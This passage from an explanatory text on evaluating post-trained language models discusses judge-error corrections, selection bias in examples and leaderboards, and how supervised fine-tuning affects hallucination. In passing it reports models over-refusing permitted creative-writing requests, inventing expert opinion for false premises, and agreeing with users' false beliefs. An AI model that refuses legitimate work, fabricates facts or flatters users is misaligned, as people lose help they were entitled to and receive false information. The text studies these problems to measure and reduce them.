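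Dividing each model's measured error rate by its own catch rate removes the false gain, since $18\%/0.9$ and $14\%/0.7$ both equal 20%. But if researchers use the average catch rate of 80% for both models, the corrected error rates become 22.5% and 17.5%, and the false gain grows from four points to five.

Pooling needs fewer human labels. Lee and colleagues showed that the correction remains valid for a new set of answers if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this condition can fail badly. The study calculated Youden's J separately for answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. A value of 0 means that the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often.

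| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers. Leniency towards a model from the judge's own family can't fully explain this, because Mistral Large showed the same pattern. In one biology comparison, correcting with shared error rates made the more accurate model appear clearly less accurate. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts gave a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

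Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, each with a confidence interval. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, researchers should not share error rates between the models. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample of human labels can easily miss a difference large enough to matter.

PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It takes the accuracy that people measured on a sample of one model's answers and adjusts it by a weighted difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full set and on that sample. For example, if people mark 80% of the sample correct, and the judge accepts 78% of the sample but 75% of the full set, a weight of one half lowers the estimate to 78.5%. The method sets the weight to reduce uncertainty, so an uninformative judge has little influence.

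Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased when the human-labeled sample differs from the answers under test. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the sample at random from the test answers, separately for each model. They then need human labels for both the SFT and the RLHF model, which reduces the savings from using a model judge. If J is low, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution, regardless of the correction used.

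## Illustrative examples and selection bias

Studies of post-training usually show a few answers from before and after training alongside their win rates and error rates. These examples make the numbers easier to understand, but the choice of examples can determine which model looks better. Selection bias is the error that results when the choice of cases depends on their outcomes.

### Four choices behind an example

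Anyone who publishes a pair of answers to compare two models has chosen the prompt, the baseline and which output to show from each model. Anyone who reprints the pair has also chosen it over other examples. Any of these choices can mislead readers, even if the outputs are quoted accurately.

To see the effect of choosing prompts, suppose that two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and that their successes are independent. On 50 prompts, the expected results are:

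| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 24.5 | 10.5 |
| First model wrong | 10.5 | 4.5 |

Supporters of either model can expect to find 10 or 11 prompts that only their model answers correctly, and they have about a 99% chance of finding at least five. If they drew five prompts at random, the chance that all five would be ones that only the first model answers correctly is $0.21^5$, or about 1 in 2,450. Five one-sided examples are therefore strong evidence if they were drawn at random, but almost worthless if someone searched for them.

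A weaker model can also produce favourable examples. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent, 50 prompts should include about six that only the weaker model gets right. Successive checkpoints of one model often fail on the same prompts, which leaves fewer such examples, but a larger pool makes up for this. If only 3% of prompts favour the weaker checkpoint, 500 prompts should provide about 15 examples.

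The choice of output matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A behaviour that has a 10% chance of appearing in each answer has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of appearing at least once in 20 samples. Someone can make a one-in-ten error look typical by regenerating an answer until it contains the error and printing only that answer. A run of good answers can also be misleading, since a model that errs 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing 20 samples without an error.

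The choice of baseline matters for examples as well as for scores. An RLHF model's answer may look impressive next to a base model's reply to a bare prompt, but ordinary next to the SFT model's answer.

People tend to share the most striking examples. If 10,000 people try a new model and 1% get an absurd answer, there are 100 absurd answers to share, and few people will post the other 9,900. Even if nobody searched for failures or misreported anything, someone who sees ten of the absurd answers online can't tell from them how common such answers are.

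### InstructGPT's printed examples

Ouyang and colleagues printed two sets of examples comparing the largest InstructGPT model with GPT-3. One set showed abilities that seemed to extend beyond the training data, and the other showed simple mistakes. According to the captions, the researchers chose the prompts to illustrate particular behaviours but did not select among the outputs. They gave GPT-3 no few-shot examples or other introductory text. They did not measure how often the behaviours occurred.

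One prompt in the first set contains a short program and asks what a list in it is for. GPT-3 writes four multiple-choice options and stops. InstructGPT gives an explanation, which the researchers describe as not quite correct. They add that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so the contrast between single outputs depended on luck. Three outputs from GPT-3 would have included at least one answer about seven times in eight.

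One prompt in the second set is "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" InstructGPT responds that some experts believe it helps the brain leave its altered state. The response then offers several other theories and ends with the caveat that no hard scientific evidence supports them. This shows that the model can accept a false premise and invent expert opinion to support it.

The example also provides a little evidence about how often the model does this on the same prompt, because a single random output would be unlikely to show the behaviour if its chance were below 5%. But if the researchers chose the prompt after seeing the answer, the example shows only that the behaviour happened once.

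InstructGPT's answer to the question about eating socks can't show how often it accepts false premises, because the researchers chose the question to illustrate that failure. The answer also doesn't show that RLHF caused the problem. GPT-3 accepts the premise too, replying that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment, and there is no answer from the SFT model to compare. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises, which could affect SFT as well as RLHF. Giving a few hundred such questions to GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT would show whether the behaviour becomes more or less common after each stage of training.

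The question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin appears among InstructGPT's mistakes because the model's answer hedges instead of stating that the pumpkin would probably explode. However, GPT-3's answer is that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the cannonball will bounce off it. InstructGPT's answer at least lists the pumpkin's destruction as a likely outcome. This pair of answers could therefore illustrate that post-training makes a model too cautious or that it makes a model more accurate, but one prompt can't establish either claim.

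An appendix to the InstructGPT paper shows answers to five more prompts, chosen from 15 to cover a range of tasks. Choosing prompts for variety carries much less risk of selection bias than choosing them by result. But the outputs were sampled at a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for GPT-3, because GPT-3 performed poorly at high temperatures. According to the paper, this puts InstructGPT at a slight disadvantage.

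### Blaming RLHF for another method's outputs

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, shows how genuine examples can support a wrong explanation. The post collected examples of mode collapse, a strong bias towards a few particular outputs, from text-davinci-002, a post-trained OpenAI model. Asked whether bugs are real, the model repeatedly replied that there was no single answer. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42.

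Raising the temperature did not restore variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. When janus changed the wording partway through an answer about bugs, the output usually returned to nearly the same ending.

The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. This was plausible because reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on a few high-scoring outputs. But janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reports discussing the odd behaviour over several months with dozens of people, none of whom corrected the assumption.

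OpenAI later published the method, called FeedME, which was a form of SFT on human-written example answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. RLHF might still have contributed indirectly, because the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models whose training OpenAI did not fully describe. If RLHF had caused mode collapse in some of those models, SFT could have copied it.

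The examples also made the model seem to evade the question more often than it did. Readers who gave it only the words "Are bugs real?" found that it began to answer evasively about 36% of the time and gave a plain yes about half the time. After reading the post, one of them had guessed that it would be evasive 90% of the time.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The strong preference for 97 did not appear. Across several requests for random numbers, the base, SFT and RLHF models showed no consistent order in how varied their choices were.

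The follow-up also tested a story in which a lawyer talks to an AI system. The original post had called it strange that text-davinci-002 kept making the lawyer leave. The base model davinci did the same in six of its first ten completions, although the test used a low temperature of 0.3. Commenters added that text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002. The original comparison had therefore used the wrong baseline as well as the wrong training method.

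The follow-up also used few prompts, and some readers rejected its conclusion. One reported that text-davinci-003 kept producing sentimental, greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 could easily write other kinds. The same reader objected to measuring variety one token at a time, because a model can vary its wording while ending every story the same way. The original post includes an extreme example, a secondhand account of an OpenAI model that was trained too hard to produce positive text and turned almost any prompt into a wedding party. Researchers need many complete outputs for each prompt to detect such repetition.

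### Measuring diversity across many outputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave each version 500 Reddit posts to summarize and sampled 16 summaries of each post at temperature 1. A model's diversity for individual posts was

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i)$$

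where $O_i$ is the set of 16 summaries of post $i$ and $D$ measures how much they differ. The researchers used three versions of $D$. One counts distinct sequences of words, with a correction for length. Another converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and subtracts the average similarity from 1. The last uses a language model to check how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other.

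The RLHF model's summaries were much less diverse in wording and meaning. The measure of contradiction did not differ meaningfully, so the summaries did not become more logically consistent with each other. RLHF also reduced diversity across a set of one summary from each of the 500 posts, but by much less. OPT, another model family, showed the same trends at several sizes.

The study also included best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 SFT outputs. Across different posts, these outputs were about as diverse as ordinary SFT outputs, or more diverse, in wording and meaning. The RLHF model's loss of diversity across posts therefore can't come entirely from using a reward model. A stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model lowered diversity further, which is evidence against the follow-up post's suggestion that the penalty should protect RLHF models from mode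 collapse.

These results are much better evidence about RLHF than the random-number examples, but they cover only summarization. Kirk and colleagues focused on that task because it gave the most compelling results. Their early tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference, possibly because their measures suit short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. They disclosed why they chose summarization, but they still selected the task by its results, so the findings may not apply to assistants in general.

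More recent evidence suggests that the loss of diversity depends on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. On average over 15 tasks, Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, while Instruct lost more during DPO. Reinforcement learning then made Think's answers more diverse in meaning on most tasks. The post-trained models still varied their wording, but often expressed the same content. Evaluators therefore can't attribute repetitive answers to RLHF without testing the checkpoint before it.

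Examples can also mislead if an SFT model's answers vary more than its RLHF successor's. Twenty samples from the SFT model will usually include some answers that are better than its average and some that are worse, so an advocate of RLHF can print one of the worst and an advocate of SFT can print one of the best. Showing one random output from each model avoids this problem but hides the difference in variety, so it is better to show several random outputs per prompt.

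### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the highest score, which will usually overstate how good that version is. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could see their variants' scores and did not have to publish results for variants they chose not to release. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's operator disputed several of their findings.

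To test how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. The gap was larger between two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

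The two sides disagree much more about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues where variants differed in true quality, the best score rose steadily as a developer tested more of them. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this disappears as new votes arrive.

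Part of the disagreement comes from what each side simulated. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response to the paper, describes a simulation of identical submissions, in which any advantage must come from luck. New votes remove the advantage that comes from luck, but if voters really prefer some variants to others, the chosen variant will keep its lead.

LMArena considers this a benefit, since the tests help developers find their best model. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use, but a researcher comparing training methods needs to know how many versions each developer tried. A method that produces one excellent model in 27 attempts may be no better on average than a rival's method tried only once. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several submissions.

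The version with a published score may also differ from the one people can use. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customized for human preference. Arena then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard. A high score for the customized version is weak evidence of how voters would rate the released one.

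Private tests also give developers voters' prompts. Singh and colleagues found that adding such data to an SFT mixture raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses a model judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show how human votes would change. It still shows that a model can improve greatly on one preference benchmark without becoming broadly more helpful.

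Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a developer later releases one of them, its score remains marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. This largely removes the effect of lucky votes, but readers still need the number of variants and all their scores to judge how selective the developer was.

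Training studies face the same problem when researchers choose a checkpoint. Ouyang and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the checkpoints that labelers rated highest as their final models. This is sensible, but those same ratings would overstate the models' quality. An unbiased estimate needs new ratings on different prompts, and the SFT baseline should have had a similar number of attempts.

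### When examples count as evidence

A single example can prove that a behaviour exists, no matter how researchers found it. The sock answer, for instance, proves that InstructGPT can invent expert opinions.

Examples can also reveal kinds of error that a study should count. One prompt in InstructGPT's appendix contains a news report and a request for one positive and one negative trend in the US job market. GPT-3 continues the article with invented statistics. InstructGPT gives two bullet points, but the first claims that recent job gains were greater than in earlier months, although according to the report they had slowed. The labeler's example answer also contains a mistake, giving an earlier number of jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000. These mistakes are a good reason to check a larger sample of answers for errors that neat formatting might hide, and to check the example answers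 used for SFT.

Choosing examples deliberately also helps explain a label. Annotators who have to mark claims as unsupported need to see a clear case and several borderline ones, and a random sample might contain neither.

To show what a model usually does, or which of two models is better, examples need different rules:

- As in an annotation study, researchers should draw the prompts at random and fix the baselines, sampling settings and number of outputs before they read any answers.
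- The study should print every output from the draw, including failures and dull answers.
- Any striking example from outside the draw belongs in a separate list, with the number of prompts and outputs that the researchers examined to find it.

Even a random sample can miss common errors if it is small. If a model gets 20% of answers wrong, a random sample of ten answers will contain no errors about 11% of the time. When comparing two models' accuracy, researchers can avoid this by grading the whole test set and then picking a few prompts at random from each of four groups: those that only the first model answered correctly, those that only the second did, those that both did, and those that neither did. Printing each group's total beside its examples keeps failures from seeming more common than they are.

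## What supervised fine-tuning does to factual accuracy

The example answers in an SFT dataset show a model how to reply, but most of them also state facts. Some of those facts will be new to the model, and training still makes it more likely to state them. Several researchers have argued that this teaches models to make things up. But SFT also teaches a model to answer the question it was asked, and can teach it to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

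### The knowledge-mismatch argument

An early version of the argument appears in Leo Gao's 2021 forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. Gao's concern is that the person who writes a demonstration may know something the model doesn't. If $h$ is that missing information and $x$ is what the person writes, the model can only reproduce the average

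$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Writing text with these probabilities is equivalent to guessing a value of $h$ and then writing as if the guess were an observed fact. Suppose an expert writes short biographies and always states the year of birth plainly. For one painter, the model assigns 40% probability to 1896, 35% to 1898 and 25% to 1901. A model that imitates the expert perfectly will choose among the three years with those probabilities and state its choice as plainly as the expert would. Even if 1896 is correct, the model will be wrong 60% of the time.

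Conversely, a model trained to imitate people who lack some of its knowledge will learn to leave that knowledge out of its answers. Gao considered this less dangerous, though it could make a model seem less capable than it is.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from it. In his example, the correct answer to a training question is "Solo". If that fact is missing from the graph, the model learns to give an answer even when it doesn't know it.

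In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) argued that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to invent answers to questions it must answer from its own knowledge. When an example answer contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model may memorize that fact, which does little harm. But developers want models to generalize from their examples, and a model that generalizes from this one learns to answer even when it doesn't know. The argument doesn't apply to stories or to summaries of a supplied text.

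The argument therefore depends on three claims: that example answers contain facts the model hasn't learned, that training rewards the model for stating them anyway, and that the model then also states things it hasn't learned when answering other questions. The second claim follows from the SFT loss, which rewards the example answer whether or not the model has learned the facts in it and gives no credit for "I don't know". The other two need to be tested with experiments.

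Even if all three are true, models can also invent facts without SFT. Gao pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already had this problem, since pretraining is also imitation, and Kalai and colleagues showed that a well-calibrated base model must make some errors. If the argument is right, SFT can make the problem worse.

### How many facts in the examples are unfamiliar

*Stick to What You Know* estimated how much of OpenAssistant, a public SFT dataset written by volunteers, was unfamiliar to the base version of Qwen 3 4B. It used the opening exchanges of 3,468 English conversations. GPT-5 mini split the answers into claims and, for each claim that required knowledge, wrote five questions. Qwen then answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if Qwen gave an answer that agreed with it on at least two of the five questions and an answer that contradicted it on no more than two.

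By this test, the model could reliably recall 79.4% of the claims. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a larger model would probably recall more, but an ordinary SFT dataset can contain many facts that a small model can't.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many facts in the training data were new to the model. They fine-tuned the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The test questions covered different facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers counted wrong answers to these questions as hallucinations.

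To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt, they collected one answer at temperature zero and 16 at temperature 0.5, which gave 170 answers per question. They called a fact highly known if all ten temperature-zero answers were right and maybe known if only some were. The capital of Toledo District in Belize was maybe known, because the model sometimes answered Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan. A fact was weakly known if none of the temperature-zero answers were right but at least one of the others was, and unknown if all 170 were wrong. Of the facts in the dataset, 36% were unknown.

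The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, when the model had learned all the examples, the unknown ones had lowered its accuracy considerably.

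Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell as predicted, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

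Training on a single category at a time shows where the errors came from.

| Training facts | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best stopping point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
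| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered all of them reliably before fine-tuning. Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on unrelated kinds of question. For example, learning new facts about where places are could make the model less accurate about who founded an organization. The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 on kinds of question absent from the training data, a little over a third as large as on the kinds included in it.

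This is strong evidence that learning unfamiliar facts can damage accuracy, but it comes from one model and one type of short question. The damage also depended on training for much longer than was useful. Fifty passes would be unusual in practice, though InstructGPT's SFT baseline was trained for 16, which also exceeds the best stopping point in this experiment. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that developers who train on many tasks at once can't always stop at the right moment for each.

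### Guessing or forgetting

The drop in accuracy on highly known questions doesn't quite fit the knowledge-mismatch argument and looks more like forgetting. A model that had only learned to guess when it doesn't know the answer should still answer correctly when it does. The model in this experiment also hadn't been trained to decline questions, so it was already answering all of them.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared three explanations for these hallucinations: limited capacity, behavior cloning, and interference between facts. They concluded that a main cause is interference among facts with overlapping representations inside the model. Limiting how far the model's outputs drifted during training reduced the problem while still letting the model learn new facts. When it didn't need to learn new facts, freezing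 some of its parameters also helped. Another study, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), also suggests interference. It found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Other experiments show that models also learn to guess. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) found in multiple-choice tests that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those examples have confident answers, the model answers confidently even when it doesn't know, but replacing those answers with admissions of ignorance makes it admit ignorance instead.

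*Stick to What You Know* tests this most directly. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the same data, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The versions were meant to differ only in whether all, half, or none of the factual claims in the ordinary answers were known. The researchers then asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
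|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Although every version contained the same number of refusals, only the model trained on known claims refused often. When the ordinary answers included unfamiliar claims, the model apparently couldn't learn to refuse because of ignorance, as the knowledge-mismatch argument predicts. However, the models trained on the 50% and 0% versions produced almost the same share of supported claims, so the harm was not proportional to the amount of unfamiliar material. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the version with only known claims and 12.6 in the version with none.

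Evaluators can't distinguish forgetting from guessing by an accuracy score alone, and the two call for different remedies. To separate them, evaluators can choose facts that the base model reliably recalls, then test the SFT model on those facts and on unfamiliar ones, telling it that it may decline to answer. Errors on the familiar facts suggest forgetting, while confident answers about the unfamiliar ones suggest guessing.

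### Learning the style of a better-informed model

A large mismatch is likely when a small model learns from the answers of a much stronger one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, taken from conversations that people had posted online. They trained for a single pass through the data. Then 71 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

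Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. The models fine-tuned to imitate it resembled it much more in form than in knowledge. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the base model's answer also contained one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model. GPT-4 judged the tone to be authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and at least 98% of the imitation models'.

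Format may explain some of the fall in accuracy. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, which penalizes a model that has learned to reply conversationally. The researchers suspected a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the test used three worked examples or none, which matters because examples would have made the expected format much clearer.

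The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the knowledge-mismatch argument. Those roughly 6,000 questions and answers also came from a model that contained more factual information, and they probably included facts that LLaMA hadn't learned, yet accuracy rose by five to seven points. With only one pass through the data, the models may have learned the task without learning many of the new facts, as happened early in training in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

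SFT can also lower accuracy when it changes only the tone of a model's answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to write more warmly and empathetically. The warmer models made more factual errors than the originals, especially when users sounded sad or stated a false belief. Fine-tuning the models to sound colder did not cause a similar loss, so the warm tone seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself. All five models were already assistants, so these results may not apply to the first round of SFT on a base model.

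### The fall in TruthfulQA scores

The result most often quoted against post-training is a 25% drop in truthfulness, reported by Li and colleagues. They applied SFT to Llama 7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, then trained one copy of each model with PPO and another with DPO. The 25% is the average fall in accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA across the models and both methods, and most of it came from SFT.

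The 25% drop in truthfulness is almost certainly relative to the starting score. The same list of results includes a 31% improvement on a test of recognizing immoral actions, where the error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The average fall was 17.5 percentage points, or 31% of the starting rate. If the truthfulness figure was calculated the same way, a model that began with 28% of the answers right would have ended with 21%, about the score expected from random guessing on questions with four or five options. In their caption, Li and colleagues write that truthfulness "slightly decreases".

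The training data came from Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For SFT, the researchers used the answer people preferred in each of about 100,000 pairs. A language model wrote these answers, and nobody selected them for accuracy. Unfamiliar facts could therefore have caused the fall, but the study did not test for this.

Another possible cause is a tendency to agree with users, which Li and colleagues suggest helpfulness data strengthens. After post-training, the same models endorsed more than 80% of a set of stereotyped statements, up from less than 40%, and again SFT accounted for most of the change. Since TruthfulQA's wrong options include popular misconceptions, a more agreeable model might choose them more often. The study shows that SFT on general preference data can make small models worse at this test, but it gives little information about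 modern models or about SFT on carefully checked answers.

### Matching the answers to the model's knowledge

If unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning examples cause errors, removing those facts should reduce errors. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta followed this approach with Llama 3 by matching the fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues introduced FLAME, an influential fine-tuning method. For prompts that ask for facts, it replaces the human-written answers with answers from the base model, on the assumption that the model will mostly state what it knows. Lin and colleagues had found that training a model on answers from a version of it with access to retrieved documents made it less factual, even though the documents supplied extra information.

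FLAME gained 5.6 FActScore points over standard training, with a win rate of 51.2%. That win rate is consistent with no change in helpfulness, since the margin of error near 50% is about 3.5 points on a test with 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval. FLAME also includes a DPO stage that rewards factual answers, so we can't tell how much of the FActScore gain came from SFT.

*Stick to What You Know* compared several ways of changing only the SFT answers, using Qwen 3 4B and the OpenAssistant data. UNIT-cut removes claims whose wording has low probability under the base model. Evidence Rewrite starts with the base model's answers, as FLAME does, but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. The study's main method, Recall Rewrite, applies the five-question test to the original human answers. GPT-5 mini then rewrites each answer without the unknown claims, keeping its structure and style, or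 replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

The table shows how many claims each trained model made on two tests. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published shares and rounded.

| Training answers | WildHallucinations, supported | WildHallucinations, unsupported | Biographies, supported | Biographies, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,059 | 2,500 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
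| FLAME (SFT only) | 7,882 | 2,900 | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 | 1,900 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 1,900 | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 1,200 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

FLAME's SFT stage did not help here, probably because training on a base model's own answers reinforces the errors in them. UNIT-cut gives the clearest evidence that training on unfamiliar claims does harm. It left the number of supported claims almost unchanged, but cut unsupported ones by about a quarter on one test and a third on the other. It also caused almost no refusals, so the improvement can't have come from saying less.

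Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it also produced the model whose refusals inflated its FActScore on the biography test. That model was less cautious on WildHallucinations, where it refused 55 prompts, compared with 2 for the standard SFT model. It made about 1,900 fewer supported claims there than the standard model and 1,300 fewer unsupported ones, which is an improvement only if a false claim does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good. The tradeoff was far better on biographies, where most of the standard model's claims were unsupported.

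The Recall Rewrite model's refusals partly reflected gaps in its knowledge. Most were about subjects on which the standard SFT model had made things up, though some were about well-known subjects. In another test, half the questions contained invented nouns and had no answer. Recall Rewrite refused 79% of these, compared with 51% for standard SFT. But its precision on the test implies that it also refused about 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% for standard SFT.

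The study used automatic tests in place of helpfulness ratings. Average performance on four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.9%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the score fell from 57.5% to 54.3% because the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. People making those requests would probably consider a refusal a serious failure, even though the refusals barely change the average. The TruthfulQA score rose only slightly, from 54.4% to 55.5%, which suggests that unfamiliar facts may not be the main reason for the fall that Li and colleagues found.

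### How SFT can improve accuracy

SFT can help a model use knowledge it already has. In Gekhman and colleagues' regression, each known example that the model learned raised its accuracy on other facts. The most useful examples were "maybe-known" facts, which the base model sometimes got right. A model trained on them answered 69.9% of other maybe-known questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for a model trained on highly known facts. Since the training and test facts were different, the model must have become better at retrieving what it had learned in pretraining.

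Both datasets had the same format and size, so these gains come from more than learning a format. They are evidence against the strongest form of the view that SFT teaches only style, even though the model acquired most of its factual knowledge in pretraining. This evidence suggests that the ideal training set leaves out unfamiliar facts but includes more than the most obvious ones.

InstructGPT's SFT models invented information less often than GPT-3 did, which a reader of Goldberg's essay raised as an objection. This is a benefit of SFT, but it doesn't contradict the knowledge-mismatch argument, because OpenAI measured invention on tasks where the prompt supplied the facts, and Goldberg had excluded such tasks from the argument.

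SFT can also teach a model to decline to answer. Goldberg thought this would be difficult because developers don't know which facts a model knows, and concluded that truthful answers require some form of reinforcement learning. Gekhman and colleagues' method offers a way to estimate which facts a model knows by sampling many answers from it. In a dataset where the model didn't know half the facts, they replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know" and trained the model again. The new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

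| Training labels for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

With relabeling, the model gave about 7 fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. If a correct answer earns one point, relabeling therefore improves the score when a wrong answer loses more than about a fifth of a point. Relabeling also protected the model from overtraining. After 50 passes through the training data, the model was still 61.8% accurate on the questions it attempted, and it attempted only slightly fewer questions.

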